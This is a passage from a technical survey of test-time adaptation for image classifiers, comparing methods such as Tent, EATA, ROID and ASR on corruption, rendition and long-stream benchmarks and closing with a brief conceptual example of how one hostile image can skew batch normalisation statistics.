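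Even modest tuning can matter more than the choice of method. In *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023) ran Tent with four step sizes on four ImageNet-C corruptions, and its average error ranged from 52.2% to 56.4%. In their main comparison, Tent and its more elaborate successor SAR were only 1.1 points apart. A paper that tunes its own method but runs other methods on default settings can therefore report an improvement due entirely to the tuning. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) likewise found that well-tuned simple baselines can match sophisticated methods.

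Some researchers have tried to choose settings using label-free substitutes for accuracy. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński, 2024) found that these substitutes work reasonably well in most scenarios, but only strategies that used some supervision, either a few labelled test images or the pretraining data, worked consistently. Only one adaptation method, which resets the model at every step, was robust to how its settings were chosen.

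Two papers offer fairer ways to compare methods. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) applied the same search procedure to all 13 of its methods. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* recommends choosing settings on ImageNet-C's separate hold-out corruptions and keeping them fixed for every other dataset. An operator is in a similar position, since a developer can tune the camera's software on artificial fog before real fog arrives.

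The other two pitfalls that TTAB identifies are that results depend on the quality and properties of the source model, and that no method handles every common kind of shift. The methods' failures include label shift and spurious correlation, in which a model relies on a cue that happened to accompany a class in training. For example, a model that learned to recognise buses by their lit windows would have this problem in a town where buses run with their interior lights off. Adapting towards confident predictions would probably strengthen its reliance on the lights.

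### The same network on two kinds of shift

Alfarra and colleagues tested the same methods on corrupted photographs and artistic renditions, using a ResNet-50 and each method's recommended settings. The table gives error rates with no time limit on adaptation and uses the highest corruption severity in ImageNet-C. SHOT, a method from 2020, adapts the feature layers so that each prediction becomes confident while the predictions overall stay spread across the classes.

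| Method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 82.0% | 63.8% |
| Blended normalisation statistics | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Tent | 57.3% | 58.1% |
| SAR | 56.2% | 57.5% |
| SHOT | 59.9% | 70.3% |
| EATA | 52.0% | 55.7% |

EATA raised accuracy by 30 points on corruptions (ImageNet-C) and by 8 on renditions. SHOT raised it by 22 points on corruptions but lowered it by 6.5 on renditions, a loss that testing only on ImageNet-C would have missed.

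Gains also vary between corruptions. EATA reduced error in fog from 75.6% to 39.9%, but on brightened images, where the source model was already much better, it reduced error only from 41.1% to 32.1%. On ImageNet-3DCC, which uses depth estimates to fit the corruptions to the scene, the gain was 13 points, less than half the gain on ImageNet-C, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

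Corruptions such as noise and blur change the low-level statistics that normalisation layers control, so these layers can correct much of the damage. A cartoon truck differs from a photographed one in shape and style, which rescaling feature values does little to correct. Nado and colleagues found that recomputing the statistics on test data reduced accuracy by nearly four points on ImageNet-V2, which contains ordinary photographs.

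### Small gains for vision-language models

CLIP and similar models were trained on much broader data, which leaves less room for some kinds of improvement. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the TTA-VLM benchmark, which compares 15 adaptation methods for these models on 15 datasets. Eight of the methods are episodic and seven are online. All start from the same weights and text prompt, and the episodic methods get the same 64 altered copies of each image.

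Ten of the datasets are fine-grained, covering narrower subjects such as pet breeds, aircraft models, textures or satellite images. The other five are ImageNet and four shifted versions of it (V2, R, A and Sketch). The table gives average accuracy for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network. TPT, which adjusts the text prompt, is the early method that later ones were designed to improve on.

| | Fine-grained sets | Shifted ImageNet sets |
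|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 55.84% | 40.70% |
| TPT | 57.80% | 43.83% |
| Best method | 59.38% (ECALP) | 44.86% (BoostAdapter) |

TPT raised accuracy by 2.0 points on the fine-grained datasets and 3.1 points on the shifted ones. Methods developed over the next several years added at most another 1.6 and 1.0 points, respectively. ECALP and BoostAdapter are online methods, which use earlier images, whereas TPT is episodic and uses one image at a time. No other episodic method beat TPT on the fine-grained average, and one, ZERO, fell slightly below the unadapted model.

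Sheng and colleagues also ran the episodic methods on SigLIP, a similar model trained with a different loss. On the fine-grained sets, only TPT beat the unadapted model, by 0.2 points, and another method lost 5 points. On the shifted ImageNet sets, three methods gained between 4.5 and 5.1 points. The best was ZERO, which drops TPT's gradient step and takes a vote among the model's most confident predictions across copies of the image.

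ZERO's average gain of 5.1 points was spread unevenly across datasets. Its accuracy rose by 16.8 points on ImageNet-A, 2.5 on ImageNet-V2 and 1.2 on ImageNet-R, and fell slightly on ImageNet-Sketch. Most of the average therefore comes from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that its makers selected for difficulty. The gain on that dataset is real, but it is little evidence of how well the method would cope with a new camera or a change in the weather.

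### Which method suits which shift

A larger comparison followed in 2026. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, tested more than 20 methods on CLIP with a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), and added ImageNet-C to the natural and fine-grained sets. These are some of the average accuracies:

| Method | What it uses or changes | Shifted ImageNet sets | Fine-grained sets | ImageNet-C |
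|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | Nothing | 57.20% | 63.76% | 25.51% |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers | 57.86% | 64.33% | 34.98% |
| TPS | A shift in each class's text vector | 63.01% | 65.17% | 27.43% |
| OnZeta | Class information from earlier images | 59.86% | 69.39% | 29.38% |
| ZERO | A vote among copies of the image | 60.93% | 64.11% | 22.95% |
| R-TPT | Text prompt, with a reliability-weighted vote | 59.63% | 63.95% | 4.54% |

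DeYO, the best method on corrupted images, gained 9.5 points on them but less than one point on either natural shifts or fine-grained subjects. TPS did best on natural shifts, and OnZeta did best on fine-grained subjects. R-TPT gained 2.4 points on natural shifts, but on corrupted images its accuracy fell to less than a fifth of the unadapted model's.

Huang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the evidence each method uses. A rendition of a truck still belongs to a class the model has learned, so extra crops of the image or a small correction to the class's text vector can be enough. With specialised subjects, the model may have learned little about what the classes look like, and a single image doesn't show enough to correct this. A method that accumulates images can gradually learn each class's appearance. This explanation fits the averages, but the methods differ in so many ways that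 it remains an interpretation.

They also varied parts of TPT and TPS separately. Raising the number of gradient steps in TPT from 1 to 20 increased accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took about 15 times as long. Using more altered copies of each image, with a single step, improved TPT's accuracy by 3.8 points. The same change improved TPS by 7.5 points, while extra steps improved it by less than 0.8. Removing the filter that discards low-confidence copies lowered TPT's accuracy by about 3 points and TPS's by nearly 8. Much of the gain that seems to come from learning therefore comes from using several copies of each image and discarding the low-confidence ones, which is also why ZERO does well without learning anything.

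Results differed under label shift, which Huang and colleagues tested by arranging images so that those of the same class tended to arrive together. Most CLIP methods avoided the severe losses that Tent suffers on such streams, but their accuracy stayed close to the unadapted model's and fell as the grouping became stronger. Two methods designed for grouped streams, MOON and StatA, improved instead. They classify a whole batch jointly, so evidence that most of the batch is trucks helps them classify the unclear images. In the most extreme arrangement, where classes arrived separately, MOON reached 71.0% accuracy and StatA 53.5%.

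### A better source model

An operator could also replace the source model with a better one, which on natural shifts gained several times as much accuracy as adapting the old one. On the four shifted ImageNet sets, the best adapted ResNet-50 version of CLIP reached 44.86% in Sheng and colleagues' benchmark. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, the ViT-B/16 version reached 57.20% without adaptation, and unadapted SigLIP, with the same type of image network, reached 67.34%. The two benchmarks may differ in small details of set-up, but these could hardly account for the 12-point gap between the two CLIP versions.

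On corruptions, by contrast, adaptation reduced error much more than switching networks did in Alfarra and colleagues' tests. On ImageNet-C, an unadapted ResNet-50 had an error rate of 82.0%. Replacing it with an unadapted vision transformer lowered the error to 70.1%, while adapting the ResNet-50 with EATA lowered it to 52.0%. Doing both lowered it further, to 43.8% for the transformer adapted with SAR.

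*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* recommends testing adaptation on the most robust model available for the task. A method that improves only weak models is of little use to someone who can install a strong one. Some operators can't, because the larger network is too slow or needs too much memory for the camera.

Better training does not always combine well with adaptation. Sheng and colleagues adapted three models that developers had tuned on labelled data after the original pretraining:

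- CoOp tunes the text prompt. Its fine-grained average with a ResNet-50 was 56.20% unadapted and 57.12% with TPT. Plain CLIP with TPT had reached 57.80%, so the two improvements together were worth less than TPT alone.
- MaPLe tunes both the text and image sides. Four episodic methods reduced its accuracy, while the online method ECALP raised it from 64.63% to 67.79%.
- TeCoA trains the image network to resist adversarial images. All but one of the episodic methods tested on it reduced its accuracy. ECALP raised it from 36.23% to 41.19%, but another online method, DPE, halved it to 18.18%.

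DPE improved plain CLIP by 1.8 points, but a good result on one source model did not guarantee a good result on another with the same basic design.

### Confidence, unfamiliar images and attacks

Adaptation changes a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. If the camera reports 90% confidence in "truck", a traffic controller may act on that figure. Expected calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. If predictions made with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, that bin has a gap of 30 percentage points.

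Sheng and colleagues found that every method they measured worsened CLIP's average calibration. With a ResNet-50 on the fine-grained sets, calibration error rose from 5.70% before adaptation to 11.30% with TPT. C-TPT, a variant designed to preserve calibration, kept the error to 6.61% but gained less accuracy than TPT. ECALP, the most accurate method on these sets, had the highest calibration error, 32.21%.

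On ImageNet and its shifted versions, ECALP had an accuracy of 46.06% and a calibration error of 52.95%. If all of that error is overconfidence, the adapted model's average confidence was 99%, even though it was wrong more than half the time. Overconfidence is unsurprising in methods that reward or select confident predictions. Re-estimating normalisation statistics does neither, and it improved calibration in earlier tests by Nado and colleagues.

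Overconfidence also makes it harder to notice images that belong to none of the known classes, such as a horse-drawn carriage in front of the roadside camera. Sheng and colleagues removed half the classes from each fine-grained set and treated images from those classes as unfamiliar. They measured how often a familiar image received higher confidence than an unfamiliar one, a measure on which random guessing scores 50%. Unadapted CLIP scored 66.2%, and all seven episodic methods tested scored 0.6 to 4.1 points lower.

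Some methods helped much more than others on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. CLIP with a ViT-B/16 classified 1.8% of them correctly, and TPT 1.9%. ZERO and R-TPT, which combine several views of the image, reached nearly 38%. However, Sheng and colleagues computed the alterations against unadapted CLIP, so an attacker who knew about the adaptation method might do more damage. When they mixed adversarial images into a stream, five of eight online methods lost more than a point of average accuracy. One, which stores information from earlier images, dropped from 35.8% to 14.8% on satellite photographs.

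### What happens when time is short

Most comparisons give the model a new batch of images only after it has finished adapting to the last one, but a camera filming traffic keeps producing images while the model adapts. Alfarra and colleagues therefore simulated a stream that delivers batches as fast as the source model can classify them. If a method takes k times as long as the source model, it adapts to one batch in k, and the most recently adapted model classifies the rest without further adaptation.

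For example, if batches arrive every 50 milliseconds and Tent needs 150 to process one, it adapts to only every third batch. The table gives the measured slowdown and the error on ImageNet-C, where the source model misclassifies 82.0% of images. TTAC-NQ needs access to the training data to adapt, and DDA uses an image generator to make each picture look more like a training image.

| Method | Time relative to source model | Error, no time limit | Error, constant stream |
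|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation statistics | 1 | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Tent | 3 | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| TTAC-NQ | 12 | 59.0% | 66.5% |
| MEMO | 54 | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| DDA | 810 | 64.4% | 82.0% |

DDA's gain of nearly 18 points vanished because it was almost always still processing earlier images. EATA still had the lowest error, 55.6%, partly because it quickly filters out images that aren't useful for adaptation. SAR also filters images, but computing extra gradients slows it down, and its error rose from 56.2% to 63.4%. SHOT, which had ranked behind SAR and Tent, overtook both. When Alfarra and colleagues slowed the stream to an eighth of its original speed or less, SAR again did better than Tent.

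Delay can also remove the benefit. On a CIFAR-10-C stream with shifting conditions and uneven classes, RoTTA, a method designed for this setting, cut error from 43.5% to 26.5% when it had unlimited time. On the constant stream its error was 49.0%, higher than without adaptation.

In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) object that this protocol gives a slower source model a slower stream, although real data arrives at a rate that does not depend on the model. The protocol also assumes that a second copy of the model can classify the skipped batches without extra time or compute. And it rounds delays up, so with batches 100 milliseconds apart, a method that takes 101 milliseconds receives the same penalty as one that takes 200.

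Their replacement measures time in milliseconds and covers three situations. In the first, a batch that arrives while the model is busy may be lost. In the second, a late answer gradually loses value, as it does for a person waiting for a photo app. In the third, a device such as a battery-powered drone has a fixed budget for adaptation and stops adapting when it runs out.

When a method loses batches, its score is the share of batches it serves multiplied by its accuracy on those batches. A method that serves a share α must have an accuracy above a₀/α to beat a source model that serves every batch with accuracy a₀. The unadapted ResNet-50 in these tests is about 18% accurate on ImageNet-C. Suppose Tent keeps its untimed accuracy of 42.7% but serves only a third of the batches. Its score is then about 14%, which is lower than the unadapted model's.

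Sreeram and colleagues tested nine methods on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in 16 timed scenarios, for 240 comparisons. CMF most often ranked first without a time limit, but another method beat it in 211 of the timed comparisons. The best method depended on both the corruption and the time limit, so an untimed ranking is a poor guide for choosing a method for a device.

### Satellite images, streets and questions

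Results on applied subjects vary widely. EuroSAT, one of the fine-grained sets, contains satellite photographs of different kinds of land. In Huang and colleagues' tests, unadapted CLIP with a ViT-B/16 classified 42.0% of them correctly. OnZeta raised this to 58.0%, while R-TPT lowered it to 34.7%. Both methods had improved accuracy on the shifted ImageNet sets, so a satellite operator could not have used those results to choose between them.

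Wang and colleagues report that Tent also works when the shift is from simulation to reality. Their network learned to label the parts of street scenes from a video game, then had to do the same in real photographs. The result usefully complements tests on whole-image labels, but the experiment used a fixed dataset and did not test the method in a vehicle.

*Robust Question Answering against Distribution Shifts with Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) reports strong improvements for systems that answer questions about text. It lists two unsolved problems, the computation needed to update large language models and the choice of hyperparameters. The same two problems limit the image methods.

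The table below gives approximate changes in accuracy relative to the source model, in percentage points and without time limits.

| Kind of shift | Typical change | Confidence in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial corruptions, ResNet-50 with batch normalisation | +13 to +30 at the highest severity | High. Several groups find large gains, though deadlines reduce them. |
| Artificial corruptions, CLIP | −3 to +4 for most methods, +9 for the best | Moderate. One broad benchmark, with two severe failures. |
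| Artistic renditions | +3 to +8 for most ResNet-50 methods, up to +5 for CLIP | Moderate. Gains recur across models, but SHOT lost 6.5. |
| Newly collected ordinary photographs | −4 with new batch statistics, up to +3 for CLIP | Moderate. Several benchmarks, all on ImageNet-V2. |
| Photographs selected for difficulty | −3 to +17 for vision-language models | Low as a guide to other shifts. The gain depends heavily on the model. |
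| Specialised subjects | −5 to +6 on average, with wider swings on single datasets | Moderate that gains are usually small, low for any new subject. |
| Changed or grouped classes | Little gain or a loss, except for methods designed for it | Moderate on the direction, low on the size. |
| Spurious correlation | No dependable gain | Low to moderate. Few controlled tests. |
| Simulation to real street scenes | A gain with Tent | Low. A developer's own test. |

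## What happens when a model keeps adapting for a long time?

Most tests of adaptation end after a few hundred to a few thousand batches, but a model in a roadside camera may run for years. On longer streams, many adapted models become less accurate than the source model they started from. Researchers call this collapse, and a collapsed model often assigns nearly every input to a handful of classes.

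### How a few mistakes take over

Collapse happens through a feedback loop. A model makes a wrong prediction with some confidence, trains on it and becomes more confident in it. Because the model uses the same weights for every image, the mistake then spreads to similar images, and the model trains on those mistakes too.

Suppose the camera keeps seeing the same four vehicles in fog, and Tent can adjust only one number, an offset added to every logit. A positive logit means "bus" and a negative one "truck". The two buses have logits of 2 and 0.5. One truck has a logit of −1. Fog obscures the other truck, which has a logit of 0.5, so the camera classifies it as a bus. With three positive logits out of four, raising the offset lowers the average entropy. At a step size of 1, the first step raises the offset by 0.06. This strengthens the three "bus" predictions and weakens the only "truck" prediction,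 so the next step is larger. The tenth step raises the offset by 0.14, and after the eleventh the camera classifies every vehicle as a bus. The updates have lowered entropy but reduced accuracy from 75% to 50%.

*RDumb* describes a similar rise and fall in accuracy in a model that sorts two-dimensional points into two classes, using a normalisation layer and a simple classifier. Under mild noise, Tent finds the setting that separates the classes and stays there. When there is much more noise in a direction unrelated to the classes, Tent can use that noise to make confident predictions. The model then passes through the accurate setting to a more confident, less accurate one, and its weights grow. The weights of a ResNet-50 that adapted without resets also grew, but only well after its accuracy had collapsed, so monitoring their size would detect the problem too late.

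A model can also lose generality before any one class dominates its predictions. Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023), in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, used Tent to adapt a ResNet-50 to 40,000 images with one ImageNet-C corruption, then tested it on the other corruptions. A higher learning rate improved accuracy on that corruption and similar ones but lowered it on the rest and on clean images. A model that has adapted strongly to fog may therefore become less accurate in rain.

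### A benchmark with 7.5 million images per run

An earlier benchmark joined the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions end to end, for a total of 750,000 images. It was too short to expose some failures, and its difficulty varied so much between corruptions that a slow decline in performance was hard to see. *RDumb* therefore introduced a longer benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC).

Each CCC image has two corruptions. One fades out as the other fades in, by a quarter of a severity level at a time, so fog might gradually turn into snow. The sequences keep an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy roughly constant, based on its measured accuracy on each combination. The three difficulty levels have target accuracies of 34%, 17% and 2%. Each level has nine runs, which combine three speeds of change with three orders of corruptions. Each of the 27 runs has 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 batches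 of 64.

The table gives average accuracy with a ResNet-50. ETA is EATA without its penalty on weight changes.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

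Recomputing the normalisation statistics for each batch outperformed Tent and CoTTA at every level. This method carries nothing from one batch to the next, so errors cannot accumulate. ETA reached 43.8% on the shorter benchmark with no sign of trouble, but collapsed on the longer one.

RDumb runs ETA and restores the source weights every 1,000 batches. This works because ETA's accuracy on a new corruption peaks after about 200 batches and then falls more slowly than it rose. In tests on four holdout corruptions, accuracy was 42.1% when resetting every 125 batches, 46.7% every 1,000, and 46.4% every 2,000.

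Results also depend on the network. With a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on CCC-Medium, EATA scored 38.5%, below the source model's 42.0%, while RDumb scored 50.2%. With a Swin transformer, another type of vision transformer, even RDumb scored below the source model on CCC-Hard, at 8.0% compared with 9.3%. Resetting limits how long errors can build up, but the model can still do worse than the source model between resets.

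Adapting for a long time does not by itself cause collapse. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent remained stable for 100 million images. Marsden and colleagues found that changes from one corruption to another could trigger collapse on CIFAR-100-C.

### Keeping the model near its source

Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, included random restoration in CoTTA to preserve what the source model had learned. The version that *RDumb* tested restores 0.1% of the weights per batch, so each weight returns to its source value about once every 1,000 batches. RDumb also resets each weight once every 1,000 batches, but it resets all of them at once. Under CoTTA, about 37% of the weights at any moment have gone more than 1,000 batches without restoration, and the restored weights are used alongside them. This may partly explain why CoTTA still collapsed.

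*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) shows that a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's gradually loses the source model. If the update after each batch keeps a share m of the old teacher, the source weights make up mⁿ of the teacher after n batches. With the usual m = 0.999, that is 37% after 1,000 batches and below 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including their errors.

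Their remedy is to freeze the teacher's weights and let only the student learn. In tests using CoTTA's loss without its other safeguards, this made little difference on one pass through ImageNet-C, where the student reached 28.8% accuracy with a frozen teacher and 27.3% with an averaged one. Over 20 passes, the student averaged 31.3% with the frozen teacher and 7.9% with the averaged one. On CCC, it averaged 27.2% with the frozen teacher and 1.6% with the averaged one, compared with 16.8% for the source model. With the full CoTTA method, a teacher that updated very slowly (m = 0.9999) beat the frozen teacher over 20 passes but did much worse than it over 100. The best setting therefore depends on how long the stream will last, which the camera's operator may not know.

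NOTE and RoTTA address streams in which similar images arrive together. As Marsden and colleagues describe them, both keep a buffer of earlier images so that the model can train on a more shuffled stream, and a long run of truck images, for example, no longer fills every training batch. Storing images takes memory, however, and may raise privacy concerns. The buffer appears to help with grouped images but not with long streams. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) reports that RoTTA's accuracy on the shorter benchmark was 29.1% with shuffled classes and 29.7% with grouped ones. On CCC-Easy, which is longer, its accuracy collapsed to 2.3%.

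ROID, the method of Marsden and colleagues, pulls all the adapted weights back towards the source after every update:

θ ← α · θ + (1 − α) · θ(source).

With α = 0.99, for example, each batch removes 1% of the distance from the source weights. If every update pushed a weight by u in the same direction, the weight would never move more than 99u from its source value. ROID also weights and filters images much as EATA does. Limiting the distance doesn't guarantee accuracy, but Lim and colleagues measured accuracies of 49.9%, 40.5% and 12.5% for ROID without any resets on the three CCC levels.

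PeTTA adjusts the strength of this pull by penalising distance from the source weights more heavily as the model diverges from them. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports stable error over 40 repeats of the same sequence, whereas versions with a fixed penalty got worse over time. Lim and colleagues found that PeTTA was more accurate than the source model on all three CCC levels, with accuracies of 36.9%, 22.6% and 6.0%. But these figures are lower than those in *RDumb* for new normalisation statistics alone, so PeTTA seems to lose most of the benefit of adapting in exchange for stability.

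### Resetting when predictions narrow

Lim and colleagues also measured how RDumb's resets affected accuracy on CCC-Hard, by comparing the ten batches before and after each reset. About 60% of resets raised accuracy, by 4.3 points on average, and the other 40% lowered it, by 11.6 points, so the average effect immediately after a reset was a loss of about two points. After a harmful reset, the model took 214 batches on average to regain its earlier accuracy, more than a fifth of the time until the next reset.

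Their method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), resets when the model's predictions become concentrated in too few classes, and it usually restores only some of the layers. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Average the logits over the batch, convert the averages into probabilities p(c), and compute the concentration C = Σ p(c) log p(c).
2. Compare C with its moving average M from earlier batches. If C is no higher than M, update the average to μM + (1 − μ)C and continue.
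3. If C is higher, restore the last r of the network's layers to their source values, where r = 0.5 + 20(C − M), up to a maximum of 1.
4. After a reset, set M back to a high starting value.

Concentration is negative entropy. For the three-class camera, it is −1.10 if the averaged logits are equal and −0.39 if they give probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The method restores the last 70% of layers if C exceeds M by 0.01, and all layers if C exceeds M by 0.025 or more. It starts restoring at the output end because earlier research found that damage from wrong labels begins there.

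ASR then tries to recover useful knowledge that the reset erased. It adds a penalty to the loss,

λ · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − aᵢ)²,

where aᵢ is an average of the weight's past values and Fᵢ its importance, based on squared gradients. EATA's penalty has the same form but pulls towards the source weights, whereas this one pulls towards weights that had adapted to earlier conditions. Weights are most likely to be corrupted just before a reset, so ASR doesn't favour recent values within a cycle. It takes a plain average over all the batches since the last reset, then blends this into the long-run average with a weight of 10%.

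Two settings, λ and μ, change with φ, the share of images on which the current model and the source model predict different classes. For a ResNet-50, λ is 5φ² and μ is 1 − 0.15(1 − φ), so if the models disagree on 60% of images, λ is 1.8 and μ is 0.94. Lim and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign of a difficult shift, but a model that has started to collapse would also disagree with the source model.

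The trigger also produces false alarms. M starts high and falls towards the current values of C. Once it reaches them, ordinary variation between batches will eventually push C above M, even in a healthy model. A one-sided batch, such as one filled with trucks from a convoy, can do the same. Lim and colleagues argue that these resets are still useful because a one-sided batch produces a one-sided update. In one test, lowering the threshold caused more false alarms and improved accuracy. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.88 between concentration and accuracy. This is presumably the absolute value, since higher concentration should mean lower accuracy.

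The table gives their results for ROID with periodic resets or ASR added. It also includes ranked entropy minimisation, Han and colleagues' method of comparing masked copies of each image.

| Network and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, source model | 33.89% | 16.87% | 1.27% |
| ResNet-50, ROID | 49.88% | 40.47% | 12.48% |
| ResNet-50, ROID with periodic resets | 49.69% | 40.05% | 15.41% |
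| ResNet-50, ROID with ASR | 51.41% | 42.80% | 22.21% |
| ViT-B/16, source model | 54.92% | 41.74% | 14.83% |
| ViT-B/16, ROID | 60.85% | 52.19% | 14.30% |
| ViT-B/16, ROID with periodic resets | 60.60% | 51.68% | 25.72% |
| ViT-B/16, ROID with ASR | 61.48% | 53.55% | 28.09% |
| ViT-B/16, ranked entropy minimisation | 66.16% | 57.99% | 10.97% |

The 44% gain that Lim and colleagues report on CCC-Hard with a ResNet-50 is relative. Accuracy rose from 15.41% to 22.21%, or 6.8 percentage points, and the adapted model still misclassifies nearly four images in five. With the vision transformer, ASR beat periodic resets by only 2.4 points. Ranked entropy minimisation was the most accurate method at the two easier levels, but on CCC-Hard it fell below the source model and its results varied widely between runs.

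Much of ASR's benefit seems to come from leaving the earlier layers alone when it resets. In tests on a single CCC-Hard run, the complete method scored 21.4%. Restoring every layer at each reset reduced this to 16.0%, while always restoring the last half gave 20.8%, so adjusting the share of layers restored added only 0.6 points. Timing also mattered, since resetting every 20,000 batches gave 17.2%. Removing the recovery penalty lowered the score by 1.2 points.

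Lim and colleagues tuned ASR's settings on 5% of a CCC-Hard run whose speed and order match one of the nine runs in their results. ASR scored 22.9% on that run, close to its average, so there is little sign that the tuning favored that run. However, all nine runs share the same kinds of corruption, so an operator whose conditions differ from CCC's could see a smaller gain. ASR also takes 0.200 seconds per batch, compared with 0.125 for ROID, which could matter on a stream with deadlines.

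### Why EATA's result changed

*RDumb* reports that EATA was the only earlier method to avoid collapse with a ResNet-50, with an accuracy of 8.7% on CCC-Hard. When Lim and colleagues ran EATA in Marsden and colleagues' shared code, they got 0.82%, below the source model's 1.27%.

Lim and colleagues report lower accuracy than *RDumb* on CCC-Hard and higher accuracy, 39.2%, on CCC-Medium, most likely because they used a weaker penalty on weight changes. In *RDumb*'s tests, reducing the penalty's strength from 2,000 to 100 moved accuracy in the same directions, from 8.7% to 3.8% on CCC-Hard and from 35.4% to 36.5% on CCC-Medium.

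Even at the same nominal strength, the shared code's penalty would restrain the model less than the one in *RDumb* if the shared code calculates importance values from clean images, as Marsden and colleagues' description of EATA suggests. EATA's official code uses clean images, but *RDumb* used the first 2,000 images of the corrupted stream. A network is usually more confident on clean images, which makes the gradients smaller and so lowers the importance values.

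This explanation is an inference, and it can't account for everything. ETA has no such penalty, but its accuracy on CCC-Medium still differed between *RDumb* (1.1%) and Lim and colleagues' tests (19.0%). Other differences between the two implementations must therefore matter, so a single reported score is weak evidence that a method is safe to leave running.

### Driving through ordinary weather

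Adaptation can fail on real driving images without errors building up slowly. In *AR-TTA*, Sójka, Cygert and colleagues tested several methods on CLAD-C, a stream of real driving images with natural changes in light, weather and traffic, and on SHIFT-C, a simulated equivalent. They trained the SHIFT-C source model on clear daytime scenes and tested it in other weather and at other times of day.

| Method | CLAD-C | SHIFT-C |
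|---|---|---|
| Source model | 81.7% | 93.4% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 70.6% | 86.0% |
| Tent | 71.1% | 82.7% |
| EATA | 70.6% | 86.1% |
| CoTTA | 71.8% | 78.6% |
| SAR | 70.6% | 86.0% |
| AR-TTA | 82.6% | 93.7% |

Every established method did worse than the unadapted source model. On CLAD-C, most of the damage came from replacing the normalisation statistics, which lowered accuracy by 11 points even without any learning. Batches were small and successive frames resembled each other, so the new statistics were poor estimates. Most of the loss was in daylight, where accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.1%. At night, it fell by only 3.5 points.

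AR-TTA adjusts the training statistics towards the new ones only as far as the measured shift seems to require. It also stores some labelled training images and blends them with the incoming ones, so that each update draws partly on correct labels. On CLAD-C, adjusting the statistics this way raised accuracy from 70.6% to 82.2%, and the stored images and blending together added 0.4 points. The complete method beat the source model by less than one point on either stream, a small gain given its added complexity and the need to keep training data.

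Restoring the weights would not have prevented most of the accuracy loss on CLAD-C, since a reset model that uses the same batch statistics makes the same errors. Lim and colleagues' tests with very small batches also suggest that resetting is not enough. On a CCC-Easy run with four images per batch, accuracy was 16.9% with ROID, 17.9% with periodic resets and 25.6% with ASR, all below the source model's 33.9%.

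### What a reset gives up

A periodic reset doesn't depend on detecting a problem, so any damage to the adapted weights lasts at most until the next reset. Methods that wait for a warning sign before resetting lack this guarantee, and some warning signs are poor. When Lim and colleagues gave ROID the reset trigger from SAR, which responds to extreme confidence, accuracy on a CCC-Hard run fell from 11.8% to 5.3%.

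After a reset, the model has to learn the current conditions again. If a camera processed one batch a minute, 214 batches of recovery would take about three and a half hours, and a reset every 1,000 batches would come roughly every 17 hours. The recovery time matters most where the source model performs very poorly, as on CCC-Hard. In mild conditions, resets do little harm. Adding them periodically to ROID lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on CCC-Easy and 0.4 points on CCC-Medium.

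A fixed reset schedule can also work on one stream but not another. On one CCC-Hard run, periodic resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0%. When Lim and colleagues made each corruption last for a random time, the same schedule lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%. Full resets also discard learning that would help when old conditions return, whereas ASR became more accurate between the first and twentieth times it encountered the same corruptions.

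An operator can combine the two approaches by partially resetting the model when its predictions narrow, and fully resetting it at a longer fixed interval in case the partial resets are not enough. Neither needs much storage if the method adapts only the normalisation layers. In a ResNet-50, these layers contain about 53,000 of the network's 25.5 million weights, and only those need a second copy.

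## Can an attacker exploit a model that learns from its inputs?

An ordinary classifier handles each image separately, so an attacker who wants it to mistake a truck for a car has to alter the picture of that truck or corrupt the training data before deployment. Adaptation removes this separation. If several road authorities send their camera images to a shared service that adapts to all of them together, an image from one authority can change how the service classifies an unaltered image from another.

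A hostile image can affect a model's predictions on other images in two ways. If the model re-estimates normalisation statistics from each batch, the image immediately affects predictions for the rest of its batch. If the model takes gradient steps, the image can also change the weights, which affects later predictions until further updates or a reset undo the change.

To illustrate the first, suppose four cars in fog score 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 on some feature, and four trucks score 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8. The batch mean is 2.0, and subtracting it makes the cars negative and the trucks positive, matching the signs the later layers were trained on. Adding one hostile image with a score of 11 raises the mean to 3.0, so all four trucks now come out negative, like the cars.

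### The first demonstration

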